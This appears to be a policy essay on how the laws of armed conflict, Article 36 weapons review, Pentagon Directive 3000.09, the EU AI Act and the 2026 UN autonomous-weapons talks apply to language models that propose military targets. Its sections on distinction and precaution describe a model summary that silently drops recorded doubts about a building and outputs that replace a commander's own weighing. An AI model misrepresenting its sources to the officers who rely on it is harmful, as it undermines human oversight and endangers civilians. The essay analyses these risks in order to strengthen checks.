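Governments could fund a shared testing service, so that rules could depend on what a model can do without the cost of testing bankrupting its developer. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones while only about five laboratories work at the frontier. There are far more small open-weight developers, so a public service would have to screen most of their models automatically and reserve its experts for the few that did unexpectedly well.

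## Rules for military use of general-purpose models

Legislators write civilian AI rules largely to keep dangerous help away from people who should not have it. Armed forces may lawfully have that help, so they are instead subject to the laws of armed conflict and any limits set by their own government. Those rules were written mostly with human analysts and physical weapons in mind, so it is hard to say which of them cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

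### How the laws of armed conflict apply to a proposed target

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. If a model lists 300 buildings as targets with 95% accuracy, the army may not attack about 15 of them. The law sets no acceptable error rate. High average accuracy does not excuse an attack on a building if the commander had reason to doubt that it was a military objective, so somebody has to assess each one.

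Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that the enemy is not using a school, house or place of worship for military action. The United States never ratified the protocol, but a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual added a similar presumption. A language model can accidentally prevent the presumption from being applied by omitting doubts recorded in its sources. If an old file describes a building as "possibly a barracks" and the model's summary calls it a barracks, the officer who reads the summary won't learn from it that the building's use was uncertain.

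Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A model could help estimate the harm, for example by estimating that a building holds three people at night and 200 in the morning. The military advantage depends on the commander's plans, which the model may not have access to, and no formula converts a destroyed radar into a number of lives. If a model produces a proportionality score anyway, an officer in a hurry may rely on it instead of weighing the harm against the advantage.

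The duty of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. This duty seems more relevant to the school at Minab than the presumption about schools is, because the people preparing the targets apparently did not know that the building was a school.

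"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty to check targets can grow as technology improves. Nobody could have expected planners in 2003 to compare every building on a list of 1,000 with years of satellite images. If a model can do that overnight, a commander will find it much harder to argue that the check was not feasible. An army that buys software to find targets faster may therefore have a duty to check them more thoroughly.

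The check would be weaker if the same software did both jobs, or if it also wrote the legal assessment, as the press has reported AI did for the strikes on Iran.

Under the laws of war, commanders are judged on the information they had or should reasonably have obtained. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime, even if it kills children. This is fair to an officer misled by a plausible summary, but it means a faulty model could cause deaths for which no individual is criminally responsible. The state would still have broken the law if its forces skipped a feasible check.

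### Whether targeting software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. It is disputed whether software that only proposes targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

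An army that lets software draw up most of its target list has changed how it chooses whom to attack. It is reasonable to call this a new method of warfare, even if the software is not a weapon. Armies have never treated everything that helps an attack as a weapon, and having lawyers review all the binoculars, maps and spreadsheets used in targeting would waste their time. But this software, unlike those tools, suggests which buildings to hit.

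A recent UN text may strengthen the case for Article 36 review. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required them to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would have fallen outside the older wording. The new wording is looser, and Sari thinks it might cover even the non-weapon parts of a network in which a sensor detects a possible target, a program analyses it and a weapon attacks it. Those parts might then need an Article 36 review as components of a weapon.

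Sari says it is unclear whether the governments intended this. The argument also depends on an autonomous weapon being somewhere in the network, so it would not apply to a model that prepares a target list for officers who then send piloted aircraft. The argument about methods of warfare suits that use better.

Lawyers cannot usefully review whether a general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT is lawful as a whole, since the same model also drafts emails. They could review one version of it, connected to particular data and doing a particular job, such as ranking air-defence sites. An update might then change its behaviour. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the matters the expert group had not settled, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting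 in September. They were discussing autonomous weapons, but the problem is worse for language models, whose developers release new versions every few months.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. As the Brennan Center points out, it does not ban weapons that find and attack targets without human involvement. Before such a weapon is developed, and again before troops receive it, senior officials must review whether it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires testing and training to limit malfunctions and civilian harm.

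Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, including human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden missile attack. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military urgently needs a weapon.

The word "appropriate" does not specify when a person must exercise judgment or about what. An officer might approve every shot, or release drones over a valley for six hours with instructions to attack any armoured vehicle. The Brennan Center thinks that broad human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough. There is a case for this flexibility, since a minefield of decoys and a crowded city call for different degrees of control, but it also lets two defence secretaries apply the same sentence very differently.

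Decision support falls largely outside the directive because of how the directive classifies weapons. A weapon is classed as "semi-autonomous" if an operator selects the targets, even if software finds possible targets, draws the operator's attention to them and ranks them, and even if the operator approves them hastily. Semi-autonomous weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment, but they do not need the senior review. A model on an analyst's computer, with no weapon attached, is even further outside the directive.

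The defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change. In March 2026, two months after Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts, the Brennan Center still described the directive as above. But it doubted that the Pentagon could carry out the directive's requirements, because the department had halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing.

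### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that a country or company supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's drafters justified the exclusion partly by arguing that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the European public must still meet the Act's duties for that model, even if an army has it adapted to rank targets. The adapted system is outside the Act, but it would come back under it if a police force later used it to look for suspects. A European army could thus benefit indirectly from safety tests done for civilians, but the Act would not require anyone to test how well the adapted system distinguishes a school from a barracks.

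### Limits in contracts and limits in statutes

A supplier can write a contract limit quickly and fit it to the known weaknesses of a particular model. But the limit applies only to that supplier's products, the two sides can change it in private, and a supplier that cannot see how the customer uses the model is unlikely to notice a breach. Anthropic's exceptions had all these drawbacks. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and would remain in force under a new defence secretary. But a statute takes much longer to pass, and a detailed technical rule could be out of date by the time it took effect.

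The Brennan Center judged in March 2026 that Congress had done very little about military AI. Much of its legislation only imposed reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for 2025, for example, requires an annual report until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The Pentagon could meet this requirement in full without mentioning a model that ranks targets for an officer.

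Stricter laws could easily leave the same gap. A bill that put Anthropic's two exceptions into statute would stop a future secretary from dropping them, but it would not regulate decision support, which the exceptions never covered. To cover a case like Minab, Congress would have to regulate how people check proposed targets. A minimum review time per target would be simple to write, but an officer could meet it by waiting. A more useful rule would require planners to check every pre-planned target against a recent image and at least one source outside the target database, with an exception for moving targets.

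Exceptions can also make a rule ineffective. A 2024 White House memorandum on AI in national security outlined safeguards such as tests for privacy risks, but let agencies waive any that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A targeting headquarters in wartime could nearly always make that claim. Waivers would be harder to abuse if they expired after 30 days and the Pentagon had to explain them to the defence committees.

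### Tests, records and casualty reports

The Brennan Center wants Congress to require testing both before and during the use of military AI that endangers troops, civilians or Americans' rights. To be 95% confident that a model adapted for targeting mistakes fewer than 1% of schools for military buildings, testers would have to show it about 300 varied images of schools without it making that mistake once. They would need another set of images for hospitals. If the developer replaced the model every two months, and testers could not reuse images that the new version might have seen in training, the tests on schools alone would take about 1,800 images a year.

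The Pentagon can afford this, having allocated at least $75 billion to AI programmes since 2016 by the Brennan Center's count. Getting access to suppliers' software may be harder. In 2025 the US Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the military drone maker Anduril was a "black box", because the army could not tell whether unauthorised users had access to data. The army has apparently dealt with that problem, but a department that cannot inspect a supplier's software has to rely on what the supplier tells it. Auditors with security clearance, from the Pentagon's inspector general or from GAO, could examine the software and the test results without publishing them.

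Records would show what happened in a real operation, while tests show how a model performs on prepared cases. A useful record would contain the model's version, the information it received, the target it proposed, any change a person made and the reason for it, and the time between proposal and approval. With such records, Centcom would not have had to tell Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether a strike that used AI had killed a particular student.

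If an officer approves 97% of the targets a model proposes, the model may be very good or the officer may not be checking. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray pictures of luggage and counting how many they catch. An army could run a similar test in exercises by adding, say, 40 protected sites to a list of proposed targets. If one officer caught 36 of them and another caught four, only the first would be providing a real check, even if both approved the same share of ordinary proposals.

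Reports of civilian harm would test the whole process, including for mistakes that the model did not flag and the officer did not notice. In 2017, Congress required the Pentagon to report how many civilians its operations killed each year. If such reports also recorded whether a model proposed or ranked the target, investigators could compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. They would have to account for the possibility that commanders use AI for harder targets. The Pentagon would also need people to investigate the strikes, and it has closed most of its civilian protection work.

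Keeping records seems the best of these measures to start with. It costs little, does not restrict what a commander may attack, and provides the evidence needed to judge whether stricter limits are worthwhile. However, only a check before the strike could have saved the school, since investigators would have read the records afterwards.

### Speed, secrecy and rivals

Armed forces object that extra checks take time they do not have. The objection is strong for a ship under missile attack, where waiting for a second source would mean losing the ship, and the directive already allows for such cases. It is also fairly strong for a mobile launcher that will move within minutes. It is weak for a building that has been on a list for years. The United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists before the war with Iran, so a fresh search of public records would not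 have delayed the first day. Software can also keep records automatically, without taking any of the officer's time.

The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold a model's test results from the public than from overseers. If the Pentagon published the conditions in which a model fails to recognise a tank, an enemy would try to create them. The defence committees and cleared auditors could still see those conditions, and the Pentagon could publish the number of civilian deaths without revealing how the model works. Secrecy also harms the military, because units that never hear about another unit's errors are likely to repeat them.

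One objection to limits on military use is that an army that accepts them will lose to a rival that does not. This is a strong argument against a unilateral ban on autonomous weapons. If an enemy jams the link between drones and their operators, drones that need approval for each attack may become useless while the enemy's continue to fight. The objection is much weaker against testing, records and verification, because these can help an army avoid mistakes such as hitting a school instead of the military base next door. An army that knows when its model is wrong also has an advantage over one that does not. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply even when the enemy ignores them.

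### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that regulates weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members, meeting in Geneva, told the treaty's expert group to draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members put off deciding whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

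Most participating governments wanted a stronger outcome. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

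Russia maintains that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the September meeting that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that states should decide how to exercise human control, and that such weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Its delegate welcomed the expert group's description of autonomous weapons and asked for several more years of work, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

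Russia is right that existing law applies, and nearly everyone agrees. The dispute is about whether that law is specific enough. An engineer cannot work out from a duty to take feasible precautions how long a drone may search without supervision. If each state sets its own limit, some will choose limits that make the duty almost meaningless.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was weakened on the last night of the meeting. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the word had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference had been removed. The meeting was closed, and Løvold's publisher, Lex International,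 campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News and Jurist describe the same outcome.

The change of verb probably matters less than the lost reference to prohibitions, because even if the conference had agreed to negotiate a binding protocol, Russia or the United States could have blocked the finished text in 2028. The experts now have a deadline but no agreed purpose, though they still have the material from September, which includes a requirement for human judgment and control. Italy's delegate said people may exercise these "directly or indirectly", which leaves about as much room for interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels".

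The new talks do not clearly cover decision support. The September description covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, when no human operator intervenes. A model that ranks buildings for an officer cannot do this by itself. However, the description refers to what a system can do, regardless of what its owner intends. It might therefore cover a program that finds a target, assigns a weapon and sends the order if the officer's approval is a setting that somebody could switch off, even while that setting is on. Governments with such programs would presumably resist that reading.

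The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of armed conflict, has also concentrated on autonomous weapons. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a legally binding instrument to regulate them should include. Three days after the Geneva decision, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, used broader language in the title of her statement to the UN Security Council, rejecting any "weapon, technology or method of war" that would put fighting beyond human control. That wording could cover software that proposes targets faster than people can check them.

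Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it separately after talks under the convention had produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons, though it could still bind dozens of other countries and make suppliers there more careful. Negotiators could include decision-support software, but many governments that support a ban on "killer robots" may want such software to help their own officers find targets.
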